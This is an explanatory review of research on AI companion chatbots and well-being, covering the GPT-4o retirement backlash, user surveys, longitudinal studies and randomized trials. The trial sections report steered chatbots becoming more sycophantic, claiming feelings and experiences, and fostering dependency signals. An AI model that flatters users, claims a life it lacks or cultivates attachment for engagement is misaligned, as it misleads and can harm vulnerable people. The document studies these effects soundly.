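OpenAI made a similar change to a general-purpose assistant on August 7, 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. It brought GPT-4o back after protests, then announced its final retirement on January 29, 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on February 13. By then, GPT-4o was also involved in lawsuits over users' deaths, and OpenAI had listed less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements.

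Some GPT-4o users reacted much as Replika users had. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments made just after the first switch, quotes a Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" and "cried all morning". Others objected to having no choice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts from the August backlash, quotes one person who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." About 13% of those posts described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model.

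Wu followed the protest for longer, collecting 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu classified them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. A post could count towards two reasons. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch.

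Posting peaked around the February retirement, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice that time and none in August. Notice may have made the loss easier for individuals while giving campaigners time to organise, and a count of posts can't separate the two effects. The hashtag also selects for people who wanted the model back, so Wu's figures describe the campaigners rather than ChatGPT users in general.

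Many campaigners said that the newer models were cold. Researchers can test this claim directly because it is about the models as well as the users' feelings. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of GPT models and found that empathy was not what had changed. Users may have been reacting to some other difference, such as tone or caution. Some may not have been talking to the model they had chosen. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the subject turned emotional.

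## Surveys and chat records

Unlike forum posts, surveys of a representative sample can estimate how many people use chatbots for company. If respondents also donate their chats, researchers can compare the chats with the survey answers.

### How common companion use is

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, asked just over 2,000 people about using AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, as part of the work that included Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial. Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals* reports that a third had done so, nearly one in ten weekly and 4% daily. They mostly used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* adds that the 33% covers the past year and that 5% used chatbots built as friends or romantic partners. Allowing for sampling error,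 the daily figure is between about 3% and 5%, or around two million British adults.

General-purpose assistants are also the most common companions among people who already talk to AI socially. Of the 467 adults in Sahandi and Banks's sample, 74.9% named one as their companion, and 19.7% named a dedicated companion app.

Figures for young people are much higher. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative Common Sense Media survey, which found that about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* takes its title from the main result of an Autonomy Institute survey of people aged 18 to 24.

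These surveys can't all be measuring the same thing. People aged 18 to 24 make up about a tenth of British adults. If four in five of them had used a purpose-built companion, they alone would amount to about 8% of adults, but the AI Security Institute found only 5% across all ages. Some of the gap may come from asking whether people have ever used a companion rather than whether they did so in the past year. The rest probably comes from differences in how the surveys distinguished companions from assistants. The figures for regular use are more informative, because "ever used" includes people who tried a companion once and lost interest.

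*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites surveys in which about one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and over a quarter of adults had used one as a personal therapist.

### What Character.AI users said and what they wrote

People who use a companion app may not say they want a companion. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% picked companionship as their main reason for using it, when the other options were entertainment, productivity and curiosity. But 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with the chatbots in their own words. Of the 237 who also donated their chats (4,664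 sessions and 464,687 messages), 92.9% had at least one session that a language model classified as companionship.

The gap doesn't mean that most users were hiding something, because people who wanted both fun and company had to drop one to answer a single-choice question. The 92.9% figure counts every donor with even one companionship session, and donors gave about 20 sessions each on average. If only one session in eight had involved companionship, about 93% of people with 20 sessions would still have had at least one.

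Role-play makes the chats harder to interpret. The team found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of sessions, and dark or risky role-play in 30.7%. A user who writes a love scene with a fictional character may be enjoying a story or may be in love with the character, and the transcript can look the same either way. The 11.8% is therefore the best estimate of how many people came mainly for company, while the other two figures show how often company becomes part of the experience. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) reports nearly the same share, with 12.24% of 404 regular users of several companion apps having started out looking for companionship. Curiosity about the technology was the most common reason, as it was among the Replika users Skjuve interviewed.

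### Companionship and well-being

The Character.AI users also rated six statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely", from 1 to 7. Their well-being score was the average of these ratings, with the ratings for negative statements reversed. Zhang's team then used regression, which estimates how one factor is related to an outcome among people who are alike on the other factors in the model.

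People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than others who used the chatbots equally intensively (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). This is probably about half a point on the seven-point scale, because the model's baseline of 4.57 only makes sense in raw points, although the paper calls its coefficients standardized. The gap was smaller but still clear when the team identified companionship from users' descriptions or from their chats. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the full sample, but not in the model based on chat records.

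Zhang and colleagues report that companionship had a stronger negative association with well-being among intensive users. Among people who mainly wanted something else from chatbots, well-being was 0.30 higher for each step up in intensity. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, that slope was 0.31 lower, or about −0.01. Heavy companionship users therefore had about the same well-being as light ones, and the gap between the two groups widened because well-being was higher among other heavy users. The pattern did not appear reliably with the other two measures of companionship. "Intensity" includes being proud of using chatbots and being sorry if they disappeared, as well as time spent, so it partly measures enthusiasm.

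The result for self-disclosure is more worrying. The same calculation gives 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30, so people who mainly wanted companionship did score lower if they were more willing to confide. Stanford University (2026) notes that self-disclosure usually has the opposite effect between people. The researchers suspect that this is because a chatbot can't confide anything in return and may respond badly to an emotional conversation. But people in distress also have more to confide. In the donated chats that the team rated as highly personal, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". People having such conversations would probably be less happy than people who discussed philosophy, whatever the chatbot replied.

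The survey only partly supports the compensation account. As the account predicts, people with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to want companionship from chatbots. But if the chatbots made up for missing friends, companionship should have been associated with better well-being among isolated people than among others, and the team found no sign of that.

According to Stanford University, intense use by people with small social networks was correlated with poor well-being. The paper's regression suggests otherwise for use in general. Well-being rose with intensity of use, with a slope of 0.25 for someone with an average network and 0.36 for someone one step below average. Isolated people were unhappier overall, but the heavy users among them were happier than the light users. Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference between the slopes as a sign that heavy use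 weakens the benefit of having friends. The data also fit the reading that chatbots help more when people have fewer friends, and this regression can't be used to tell which is right.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, had more favourable results. People who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had little human contact. Among users, however, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. Neither the Chinese nor the American survey used a random sample, and both questioned people only once, so neither can show what caused these differences.

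### The same users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice to find out how use develops. They first surveyed 1,182 adults between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them answered again after an average of about 12 months. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the chatbots. The main analysis counted their use as zero, and the results were consistent when they were excluded.

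Among the 331 people who continued, the number who described the chatbots in companionable terms rose from 173 to 217. People who had used them intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided more, even if they hadn't originally come for companionship. They were also more likely to continue, with about twice the odds for each step up in intensity. People who had come mainly for company were no more likely to continue than anyone else.

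How much people used the chatbots in the first survey didn't directly predict their well-being a year later, once the model took account of their earlier well-being. Use at the time of the second survey did go with lower well-being. Zhang's team then tested whether this was because chatbots displaced time with people. The test combines two estimates:

1. People who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person. The coefficient was −0.17.
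2. People who spent more time with others in person had higher well-being. The coefficient was about 0.15.

Multiplying them gives the indirect effect, the part of the association that runs through time with people:

−0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.026

The paper gives it as −0.02. These coefficients are in standard deviations (typical distances from the average). A user whose use was one standard deviation more intensive than average would be expected to have well-being about a fortieth of a standard deviation lower by this route. The published figures for the individual questions imply that a standard deviation of the well-being score is about 1.4 points, so the difference is around 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Changing one of the six answers by one step would move a person's score by 0.17, more than four times as much.

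The effect through in-person contact, −0.026, is statistically significant, which means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for it. It accounts for only about 30% of the estimated link between chatbot use and well-being, and the remaining direct association is −0.06. Zhang and colleagues write that lower in-person contact mainly explained the link, because the direct association was no longer statistically significant. The shares are similar for the other two measures of use, companionship and self-disclosure. Even with an average effect this small, a few people could have largely stopped seeing their friends.

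#### Dropout and timing

Of the original participants, 62.9% did not take the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the website that recruits people for such studies, so the researchers could no longer contact them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start than those who dropped out, had been less intensive users, and were more often single. Happy heavy users were therefore the most likely to drop out, which can make heavy use look worse among the remaining participants than it really is.

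Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which uses each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning and adds that estimate to the later models. The correction depends on what the researchers measured and on the model's assumptions. If people dropped out because they had found a partner, started a demanding job or become too depressed to answer surveys, their first answers might not have predicted it.

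The timing is a bigger problem for the displacement account. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, along with well-being and current chatbot use, so they can't tell whether anyone's social life had shrunk. A user who had always spent evenings alone would look the same as one who used to go out and now stays in with Character.AI. Depression could also come first, leading people both to see less of their friends and to chat more. When the team replaced current use with simulated values from earlier in the year, the link with well-being stayed negative but weakened the more those values relied on the first survey. We would expect this if much of the link reflected how people felt when they answered.

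### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Surveying people more times helps to establish the order of events. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered all four times. In each round, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially in the past four months, which could mean seeking companionship or only asking for advice on a life decision.

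People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey round tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose use increased also tended to feel more isolated in the following round. This supports the idea that loneliness and chatbot use each lead to more of the other, so the compensation and displacement accounts could both be partly right.

But the finding that chatbot use predicted loneliness depends on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. It appeared when they used a single question about isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that people's general sense of connection is stable, whereas isolation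 comes and goes. That is plausible, but an effect found on only one of two measures could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

They also asked about events such as moving house, having a child or breaking up, any of which might cause both loneliness and chatbot use. People felt less connected after a break-up but didn't use chatbots more, which makes that explanation less likely. Events they didn't ask about, such as a friend drifting away, could still cause both.

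Social use didn't increase significantly on average during the year, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports growth in Britain. Use may have risen since Folk and Dunn's surveys, or new people may be starting while existing users' habits stay the same. In either case, the loop doesn't seem to have led most people to use chatbots more and more.

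### Early signs of problematic use

Besides loneliness, another possible harm is problematic use, which a person finds hard to control and which interferes with the rest of life. Suh and colleagues studied it in people who had taken part in a five-week experiment with AI. When the experiment ended in August 2024, participants rated their motives for using AI: to escape from problems, to have company, to be entertained or to get things done. A year later, 114 of the original 149 answered questions about problematic use.

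Every motive predicted higher scores for problematic use, including the purely practical one. People with any social motive scored about half a point higher on a 1-to-5 scale than people with none. How people used AI seemed to matter more than how often they used it. When the researchers tested each factor separately, using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%.

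Few participants had much of a problem, though. The average score was 1.62, only seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree". The study therefore mostly distinguishes people with hardly any symptoms from people with a few, which matters for how to read "early" in the title. Suh's team also didn't measure problematic use at the start, so some participants may already have had the same score in 2024.

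Another problem with the 77% figure is that the two questionnaires overlap. The original scale for problematic use counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom, which is close to using it "to manage my feelings". Answers given on the same day to such similar questions will correlate to some extent, whatever caused what. The team also left out the questions about distress without access and, more importantly, failed attempts to cut down, to avoid duplicating another questionnaire.

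In the study, loneliness in 2024 was almost unrelated to problematic use in 2025 (a correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Loneliness in 2025 was moderately related to it, at 0.29. If loneliness were the main cause, we would expect loneliness in 2024 to predict problematic use in 2025. But with 114 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and the people who dropped out were more impulsive and more likely to have had a mental health condition than those who stayed.

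### Types of user

Average effects could be small because companion chatbots help some people and harm others. Liu and colleagues looked for such differences in a survey of 404 people who had used a companion at least weekly for a month or more. Session length had a correlation of only 0.10 with loneliness, so it accounts for about 1% of the differences in loneliness between people. How often people chatted had no reliable relationship with loneliness.

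The full model explained about half of the differences in loneliness, but mostly through factors that would make people lonely even without a chatbot, such as neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad) and having few friends. Problematic use was also associated with loneliness, while session length had no reliable link of its own. Long sessions could still add to loneliness by leading to problematic use, but the model would leave out that part of their effect because it holds problematic use constant.

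The team then used a program to sort the users into seven groups with similar answers.

| Group | Share of users | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light users | 14.6% | Average | High |
| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | Average | High |
| AI-wary light users | 11.9% | Average to low | Low |
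| Socially challenged frequent users | 10.9% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |
| Disengaged light users | 7.7% | Minimal | Average |

The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users had the highest scores for problematic use. The first group had adequate social lives and said that the chatbot had improved them, while the second group preferred chatbots to people. Someone who screened users only for dependence would treat the two groups alike.

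The seven groups in the table overlap too much to be treated as seven kinds of person. A silhouette score measures how well people fit their own group compared with the nearest other one, from −1 to 1. The average here was −0.04, so a typical user fitted a neighbouring group about as well as their own. The groups' different levels of loneliness aren't a separate finding, because the program used loneliness, among other things, to sort people. And because the survey happened only once, it can't show whether fulfilled users later become lonely.

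Other researchers have divided users differently. Sahandi and Banks list earlier typologies with two to seven groups, including one that sorts voice assistants into servants, partners and masters. Their own five groups lie on a single scale from practical use to intimacy, and practical and companionable motives often occur together. The number of types depends largely on which questions researchers use to sort users. Across these studies, two people can use a companion equally heavily and be in very different situations.

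### How many ChatGPT users are in trouble

Surveys of a few hundred or a few thousand people can't count rare problems well, but OpenAI can search the conversations of hundreds of millions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games and role-play. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by Phang and colleagues, used an automated analysis of more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. Some people can therefore be very involved even when the overall percentage of such messages is low.

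In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for two more serious problems in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Each has two denominators:

- **Emotional reliance:** 0.15% of the people active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company was looking for attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being.
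- **Suicide:** 0.15% of the people active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appeared in 0.05% of messages.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week in each category. Some people may be in both. The yearly total could be about the same if the same people return every week, or many times larger if most are in crisis for only a week or two.

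The emotional reliance figure is far below the 4% of Britons who use AI daily for company or support, but the two are compatible because most people who seek comfort from a chatbot don't neglect their lives for it. It is also far below the 9.8% of messages in which Nguyen and colleagues found possible overreliance, but they studied companion apps and counted much milder behaviour.

Rare problems are hard to count even with a lot of data. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who weren't suicidal, it would produce 800,000 false cases a week, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably, and outside researchers can't check them without access to the conversations. The count also includes people who were suicidal before they used ChatGPT, so nobody can tell from it whether the conversations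 helped or harmed them.

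## Randomized trials of companion chatbots

A randomized trial can show whether a chatbot helps or harms people if it compares the chatbot with the right alternative. Researchers have compared companion chatbots with doing nothing, playing word games, texting a human peer and using a different version of the same chatbot. Some results seem to conflict only because the trials made different comparisons.

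### Relief after one conversation

The most favourable results come from short experiments. De Freitas reports that in his group's studies, chatting with an AI companion reduced momentary loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or doing nothing, and about as much as chatting with a human stranger. The comparison with YouTube is useful because any pleasant distraction might briefly reduce loneliness. The companion also did better than an AI assistant built for tasks, so its manner probably mattered as well as the act of typing to a chatbot. De Freitas attributes the relief mainly to feeling heard.

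A conversation with an AI can also create closeness quickly. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized studies, with 492 participants in total, based on the "Fast Friends" procedure, in which partners answer increasingly personal questions. In emotional exchanges, participants felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. People who use companion apps know they are talking to an AI, so these results probably overstate how well an AI would compare with a person in ordinary use.

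### Three weeks with Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested whether regular chatbot use changes people's social lives. The study randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 either to text with Replika or to play word games, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. On days 1, 7, 14 and 21, participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness and "social health", which includes feeling part of a community.

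On average, the Replika group ended up neither better nor worse off than the group that played word games, but the trial was small. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 90 people, and a simple comparison of final scores would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Repeated questionnaires improve those odds somewhat. Ten minutes a day with Replika is therefore unlikely to change the average volunteer's social life a lot in three weeks, but the trial could have missed a small change.

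Guingrich and Graziano also found that, within the Replika group, people who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. The researchers suggest that this is how chatbots influence people's social lives, and that it may be a cause for concern.

"Affected" here can mean helped or harmed, because the main measure was how far participants' ratings of the chatbot's influence were from 4, the neutral point. Someone who answered 6 because Replika had helped them get on with their family scores 2, as does someone who answered 2 because it had harmed those relationships. The researchers also did not assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike, so someone who takes the chats more seriously may both describe Replika as more human and credit it with more influence.

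### Human peers and well-being apps

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues found that daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a highly supportive chatbot. Their study was preregistered, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. beSpacific covered the result in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

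De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly face to face before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The meeting seems the more serious problem, because it made the peer someone the participant might run into again. But the chance of meeting again is also an advantage of human contact. A peer can also introduce you to their friends, which a chatbot can't do. A trial that removed every such difference would leave out much of what makes people good company.

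Other trials have found improvements over several weeks. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented AI companion reported better well-being, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students given nothing. In a two-week trial with 202 people, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that an AI counsellor built on GPT-4o reduced depression, anxiety and loneliness compared with a control group. A humanlike version relieved loneliness better than a plainer one, which was better at relieving stress. A week after the trial, only the improvement in anxiety remained.

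One possible reason these apps helped when Replika apparently didn't is that they were designed to improve mental health, so they may have offered exercises or advice that an ordinary companion doesn't. Another is that the campus trial compared its app with nothing. Students who receive a new app and know it is supposed to make them feel better may report feeling better partly for that reason. Word games control for some of this, because both groups then have a daily task and regular contact with the researchers. Telling these explanations apart would take a trial of a wellness app against word games, or of Replika against nothing.

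### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

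In the latest version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations themselves differed. An engaging voice didn't make people measurably more dependent than plain text did, and neither did talking about personal matters. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. If all the versions had made people lonelier by the same amount, the groups would still have looked the same.

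Participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This is only a correlation, because participants were randomly assigned a version but chose how long to talk to it.

For example, if a participant's partner moved out in the second week, the break-up might have made the participant chat for an hour every night and also end the month lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't correct for this, because the break-up happened later. The survey by Folk and Dunn that Hedrih describes supports this concern, since people who felt isolated tended to use chatbots more in the following months.

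Two of the four outcomes, dependence and problematic use, are also close to heavy use by definition, since someone who depends on a chatbot or can't control their use will usually spend more time on it. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more and were more drawn to it socially also scored higher on both outcomes, but the trial did not randomly assign trust or social attraction.

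None of this shows that heavy use is harmless. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign how much each participant uses a chatbot, for instance an hour a day for some and five minutes for others.

### How a steering vector sets the dose

Kirk and colleagues instead randomized how strongly the chatbot acted as if it wanted to befriend people. They call this relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes joking, claiming to have feelings or life experiences, confiding in the user and acting personally invested in them. They used a steering vector to vary it in small, even steps.

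As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length. At one layer, the researchers add it to the activations:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector the researchers add. At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1, they add the whole vector and the model becomes much warmer and more personal. At λ = −1, they subtract it and the model becomes cold and formal. The trials used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

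Kirk and colleagues had AI models write thousands of conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained a vector so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They trained 32 such vectors and picked one that changed the model's manner a lot while keeping its replies coherent. They applied it at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

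The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can often talk a model out of such instructions. When simulated users said things like "act more like a tool", models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even at stronger doses than the trials used. Participants therefore got roughly the dose they were randomly assigned, whatever they said to the chatbot. In a separate study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose.

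The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. In tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials only used values between −1 and 1, but the warmer models in that range probably also agreed with people more. Any effect of "relationship-seeking" may therefore be partly due to sycophancy.

### The two trials

Kirk and colleagues chose 3,534 British adults to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who began, 91% finished, and dropout rates were similar across all versions of the chatbot. In the shorter trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

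Each trial randomly assigned participants to a dose, to conversations about personal matters such as health and relationships or debates about British politics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants were not randomly assigned to the long or short trial, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

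The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with people who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. The first ten differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Found it engaging | +7.4 |
| Liked it | +5.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 |
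| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when the week's chats ended | +6.0 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 |
| Saw it as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Felt that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Believed that AI is conscious | +4.9 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 |
| Social health | +0.04 |

The differences in helpfulness and the two health scores could be due to chance, but chance can't easily explain the others. Making the chatbot warmer changed how people felt about it and what they thought it was, but they didn't find it more useful or become healthier.

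### More warmth is not always more appealing

The averages in the table hide a curve. People found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, at a moderate dose of 0.5. At the full dose of 1, both fell back. Kirk and colleagues described the curve with an equation of this form:

outcome = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

For engagement and attachment, b was positive while c and d were negative. If the dose λ doubles from 0.5 to 1, the bλ term doubles, but the cλ² term quadruples and the dλ³ term grows eightfold. Because the negative terms grow faster than the positive one, the curve turns down at higher doses.

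Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that keeps claiming a life of its own may come across as false. The team checked that the replies stayed coherent at high doses, so bad writing is an unlikely explanation. The peak's location is less certain than its existence because the trial tested only two doses above zero. The most appealing dose could be 0.3 or 0.7. For comparison, the team placed the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28.

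The result also suggests that a company that wanted people to come back would make its chatbot moderately affectionate, not ever more affectionate as some fear. Attachment, too, was strongest at a moderate level of affection.

### Falling enjoyment and rising distress

People rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. A developer who asked people to rate one short chat would have overestimated the lasting appeal of relationship-seeking behaviour by almost a factor of three. This directly supports the concern that quick ratings push models towards a manner that people value less over time.

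Separation distress, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, and these ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was also faster with the relationship-seeking versions. In terms of liking and wanting, people wanted the AI more while they liked it less and got less from it.

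However, the rise in sadness came mainly from the final week. On the first three Fridays, participants were saying goodbye for the weekend. On the fourth, they were permanently losing daily access to the chatbot, and a study that 93% of them said they enjoyed was also ending. They may have been sadder because they faced a bigger loss, not because they had grown more dependent over the month. The difference between doses is harder to explain this way, since everyone faced the same ending, but the faster growth in sadness with warmer models was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

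After four weeks with a relationship-seeking model, people also thought they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points after adjusting for their answers at the start. Talking about personal matters had a slightly larger effect, at 7.5 points. It also increased reliance by 8.6 points, three times as much as using a relationship-seeking model did. Some of that increase reflects how reliance was measured. The questions asked whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot about their problems between sessions, and someone who has spent a month debating policy with it has less reason to wish that. Even so, anyone who wants to limit reliance on chatbots should probably consider what people use them for as well as how friendly they sound.

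### The 44% who said goodbye

Because people may not report their feelings accurately, Kirk and colleagues also measured participants' behavior. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between a last conversation to say goodbye and leaving immediately. Payment was fixed, so staying took time and earned participants nothing extra, but 44% stayed. Their average separation distress was 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 among those who left.

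Some of the people who said goodbye may only have been polite, or curious about what the chatbot would say. The one-session trial suggests roughly how many people would say goodbye without having formed a bond. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one session. This doesn't mean people were twice as likely to say goodbye, as Kirk and colleagues put it, because odds are not probabilities. If 44% said goodbye after a month, the odds were 0.44 / 0.56 = 0.79. Dividing by 2.02 gives odds of 0.39 after one session, or 28% of people. If the two groups were otherwise alike, politeness and curiosity could account for more than half of the goodbyes after a month, and something that developed during the month for the rest.

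People said goodbye most often at the moderate dose, but also fairly often to the coldest model, so relationship-seeking models as a group didn't clearly receive more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses. Those people may have been hoping for some warmth at the end.

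### One extra person in 23

To estimate how many people showed a worrying pattern, Kirk and colleagues checked whether each participant's enjoyment of the chatbot and separation distress rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% enjoyed the chatbot more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23.0% enjoyed it less but became sadder to leave it, a pattern the researchers call signals of dependency formation.

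The pattern was more common with relationship-seeking models, with an odds ratio of 1.28. Odds ratios are hard to picture, so the team converted it into a number needed to harm. This is the number of people who would have to use a relationship-seeking model, instead of a relationship-avoiding one, for one additional person to show the pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with one − risk with the other)

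The calculation needs a starting risk, and the published figures imply that about 21% of people with relationship-avoiding models showed the pattern. From there:

1. A risk of 21% corresponds to odds of 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
2. Multiplying by the odds ratio gives 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
3. Odds of 0.340 correspond to a risk of 0.340 / 1.340 = 0.254, or about 25%.
4. The difference is 0.254 − 0.210 = 0.044, and 1 / 0.044 is about 23.

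An earlier version of the paper gave an odds ratio of 1.32 and one extra person in 20, which fits the same starting risk, since that odds ratio raises 21% to 26%. The latest version gives one extra person in 11 when it compares people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model, which is closest to real companion use, with people who debated politics with a relationship-avoiding model. That corresponds to a rise from about 18% to 27%.

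The "one in 23" estimate is imprecise. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025, which implies a usual 95% interval from about zero to nearly 9 percentage points, or from almost no extra people to one in 12. The evidence for the combination of warmth and personal conversation is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

"Harm" is also a strong word for what the researchers counted. They used only the direction of each person's trends, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who became miserable without the chatbot. Neither had necessarily tried and failed to cut down, or neglected their work or friends. The number is best read as an early warning about one pattern of feelings, and multiplying it by the number of chatbot users would not give the number of people with a dependence problem.

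### Beliefs about consciousness

At the end of the month, most participants still thought that AI isn't conscious, but those who had used relationship-seeking models were less sure. These models raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points and ratings of whether it really is conscious by 5 points. The second score combined direct questions about consciousness with questions about whether AI is aware of its own existence or feels pain when insulted. These questions were about AI assistants in general, so the effect extended beyond the chatbot each participant had used.

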